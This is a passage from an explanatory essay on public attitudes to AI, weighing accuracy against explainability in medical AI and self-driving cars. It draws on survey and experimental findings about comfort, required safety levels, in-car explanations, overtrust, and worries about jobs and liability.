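Danes asked about medical AI in 2021 seemed to want the reverse. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, gave 1,027 adults a series of 12 choices. Each choice offered three AI systems that differed in six ways, or none of them. The pattern of choices shows how much each difference mattered:

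| What differed between the systems | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Whether a doctor or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well it performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the disease is | 1.5% |

Based on the published scores, an explained system that is only as good as a doctor scores 0.787 (1.106 − 0.319), and an unexplained system that is significantly better than a doctor scores −0.569 (0.267 − 0.836). In the usual model of such choices, the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to e raised to its score, so people would pick the explained system about 80% of the time if nothing else differed.

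Performance may matter more to Danes than the 6.6% suggests, because a feature's weight depends on the gap between the best and worst versions on offer, and even the worst system performed as well as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues say that including systems worse than doctors would probably have raised the weight of performance. People may care a great deal about accuracy until a system is good enough, and then care more about other things.

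That can't be the whole explanation, because the British jurors chose a system that outperformed experts over one that matched them and could partly explain itself. The jurors had spent days considering how a wrong diagnosis affects a patient, while the Danes compared short phrases such as "somewhat better". The Danish scale also used a doctor's explanation as its standard, so a top score required only the kind of explanation people already give each other.

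### From AI in general to cars

None of these choices between accuracy and explanation was about driving. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed surveys from 29 countries and found that people's reactions to AI depend on what it is used for, so attitudes to one use are a poor guide to attitudes to another. Americans, for example, worry more than average about driverless cars but are close to average on robotic surgery.

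The jurors' reasons suggest that people would value accuracy over an explanation when a car is about to brake. As in the stroke case, mistakes do immediate physical harm, speed is essential, and the person in danger can't use an explanation to do better next time. After a crash, the situation is more like the criminal case, so someone who prefers results when choosing a taxi could still reasonably prefer an explanation if a taxi hit a relative.

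The Danish result is harder to apply to driverless cars. Having a doctor responsible for the decision accounted for nearly half of the weight, and a driverless taxi has nobody in that position. Patients also usually stand to benefit from the system that might make a mistake, while a pedestrian put at risk by a driverless car may not benefit from it at all.

Participants in all three studies also had no reason to doubt the stated accuracy. With real self-driving cars, someone has to measure accuracy, and the public has to believe the measurement. The studies are therefore evidence of what people value, but not of whether a company's crash figures would persuade them.

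### What people said about cars in 2026

In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car. Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% would be very or extremely comfortable.

Britain was the most wary of the countries in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. These totals come from the full results printed in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*:

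| Country | Very or fairly comfortable riding | Very or fairly uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% |

Americans' opinion of driverless cars may be improving. In September 2025, 25% were very or somewhat enthusiastic about them (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2025), compared with 32% in May 2026 (YouGov, *Driverless Cars*, 2026).

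In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were very or extremely comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding may not have caused this difference, because past riders chose to ride. Only 5% of the sample had ridden, so the figures imply that about 30% of the very or extremely comfortable people had done so, against about 3% of the rest. If riding had no effect on anyone's comfort, comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to have tried it. That is possible, since people who dread the idea have little reason to book a ride.

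In a survey by the car-market company Cox Automotive, 83% of riders said their opinion had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*. This is better evidence that riding has an effect, though it relies on riders' memory of their earlier views and still leaves out people who refused to ride. InsideEVs reports that people in cities where Waymo operates are more accepting, but those cities may have been more open to the technology from the start.

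Cox's respondents may also not be typical. According to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, 18% of them had used a robotaxi. Pew found 5%, and Batur and Pendyala of Arizona State University found about 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults. Cox's figures for people who have never ridden in one are less affected because they exclude riders.

### Would a guarantee be enough?

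One American survey came close to testing the claim directly. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, found that 53% of people would never ride in a self-driving taxi and another 26% weren't considering it. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* reports that 42% still refused when asked to assume the cars were 100% safe. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that 32% would choose a human driver even if the robotaxi were guaranteed safe and cheaper.

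No real guarantee could promise perfect safety. If two in five people are unwilling even with that promise, a truthful one would probably persuade fewer than three in five. Some respondents may not have believed the premise, but a company offering a guarantee would face the same disbelief.

People can also accept that self-driving cars are safe and still not want to ride in them. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable about the cars, yet they tend to think the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults in October 2025 which taxi they would take if cost and convenience were equal, 85% chose one with a human driver and 6% chose the driverless one.

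These answers are hypothetical, and people often get used to things they once said they would never try. Waymo has no trouble finding passengers in the cities where it operates, but it could fill its cars with a willing minority, so its bookings don't show that most people accept self-driving cars.

### How safe do people want the cars to be?

In the Cox survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. In a study published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. One group judged human-driven cars and the other judged self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues then identified the risk levels that the two groups accepted equally often. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Half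 of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

Being four to five times as safe means having 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would just meet that standard, but the 68% reduction that IIHS found across all the crashes it counted would not. Nobody can say yet whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths by that much.

A hundredfold reduction would be almost impossible to demonstrate by driving. RAND used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, and a hundredth of that is about one death in 9.2 billion miles. To show that it was that safe, a fleet would need to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death, by the rule of three. This would take more than 130 years at Waymo's current 4 million miles a week, so anyone who requires that standard would need evidence other than a crash record, such as simulation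 or proof.

In studies of 4,566 people published in 2021, Azim Shariff and colleagues found two reasons for such high demands. People are more reluctant to rely on an algorithm than on a person, and most people think they drive better than average. Suppose a woman believes that she has half as many crashes as the average driver. A car with 60% fewer crashes than average would seem only 20% safer than her own driving, because 0.4/0.5 is 0.8. If she overestimates how safely she drives, she underestimates the car's advantage. But she may be right about her driving, because the average includes drunk drivers.

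People also have to hear about a good safety record before it can persuade them. In March 2025, 34% of Americans thought that widespread driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries, according to YouGov. By September the share had risen to 42%, although Waymo's published safety record had stayed good. Avoided crashes don't make the news, but a video of a robotaxi driving into roadworks can reach millions of people.

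Some critics know the record and still find it inadequate. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS result but calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. A city could instead work on slower streets and better buses. More driving data like this would not answer the objection, because it is to using human drivers as the benchmark.

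### What explanations do for people in the car

Explanations might persuade some people whom results don't. In a 2015 experiment at Stanford University, Jeamin Koo and colleagues had people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Before it braked, some drivers heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing.

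Drivers preferred hearing only the reason for the car's action, and they drove better with it than with only a description of the action, which led to poor driving. They drove most safely when they heard both, but this also caused more negative feelings. Robotaxi passengers can't steer in response to what they hear, as these drivers could, so a spoken reason can offer them mainly comfort.

The timing of an explanation also matters. In a simulator study of 32 people, Na Du and colleagues (2019) found that participants trusted the car more when it explained itself before acting, though their anxiety didn't change. But a car braking for a child who has run into the road has no time to explain first, so explanations are likely to come too late in the most alarming moments of a ride.

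Detailed explanations can make people feel worse, sometimes for good reason. Daniel Omeiza and colleagues at Oxford University (2024) gave 39 people simulated rides with either specific or vague explanations. Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car made few mistakes in detecting objects around it. When it made more, they became more anxious because the specific explanations revealed the mistakes. Honest explanations should reveal mistakes, but this gives a company that wants calm passengers a reason to keep its explanations vague.

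### Wrong explanations and too much trust

Robert Kaufman and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people simulated drives in which a self-driving car drove the same way whether its explanations were right or wrong. Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and led them to rate its driving as worse. The effect was stronger when the mistake was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

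Whether those people were misled depends on how the explanation is connected to the driving. A wrong label from CW-Net is a sign that the car may do the wrong thing next, but a wrong sentence from ORION is little evidence of how the car will drive. A passenger cannot tell which kind of explanation her car is giving.

Overtrust, which means relying on a system more than the evidence justifies, is more dangerous than trusting it too little, and a convincing explanation can cause it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people work with an AI on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

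Suppose people accept 80% of a system's good decisions and 50% of its bad ones without explanations. If explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%, trust has gone up by ten points, but people are no better at telling good decisions from bad. Explanations improve judgement only if they widen the gap, for example by raising the first figure to 90% and lowering the second to 30%. Researchers can't tell these outcomes apart from a survey that asks passengers how comfortable they feel.

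Telling people about a car's limits may not prevent overtrust either. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The researchers explained the system's limits and told the drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. After about half an hour, the car failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path, and 21 drivers crashed into the obstacle while looking straight at it. Because the car had handled everything until then, they expected it to handle this too.

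CW-Net's labels corrected a professional safety driver's mistaken belief, but ordinary passengers may not benefit in the same way. To find out, researchers could show people rides from a good planner and a bad one, with and without explanations, and check whether the explanations make them more comfortable with the good planner and less comfortable with the bad one. Most experiments with passengers have measured trust and comfort without testing whether they match the planner's quality.

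### Jobs, blame and control

Some objections have little to do with safety or understanding. GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* reports a British survey in which nearly a quarter of opponents named safety as their main fear, but 17% named the lack of human control, 12% hacking, and 11% insurance and liability. The Danes who put so much weight on a doctor's responsibility may have had a similar concern about who is responsible for a mistake. An injured cyclist needs a law that makes somebody responsible, as Britain's does. An explanation of the network might help her win a lawsuit, but neither it nor a low crash rate establishes whom she can sue.

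Ownership is a separate worry. In an April 2026 poll by Opinium, 41% of people agreed that only companies from Britain or allied countries should operate driverless vehicles on British roads. Understanding how a car recognises pedestrians would not reassure someone who worries that a foreign government might control it.

The most common of these worries is about work. In the 29 countries Bautista and colleagues studied, about six in ten adults fear that AI will take over many jobs. In YouGov's study, more than 60% of Britons expect driverless vehicles to be bad for employment. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, analysed answers from 4,631 members of Pew's survey panel. About 85% expected job losses and 46% expected a wider gap between rich and poor, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*. People with more education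 or higher incomes were more willing to ride but also more likely to expect these harms, so willingness to use the cars doesn't imply approval of their effects on other people.

Better results could make this worry worse, because safer and cheaper cars can replace people who drive for a living sooner. Britain's GMB union has asked for a plan to help taxi drivers through the change, possibly with a fund to pay for it.
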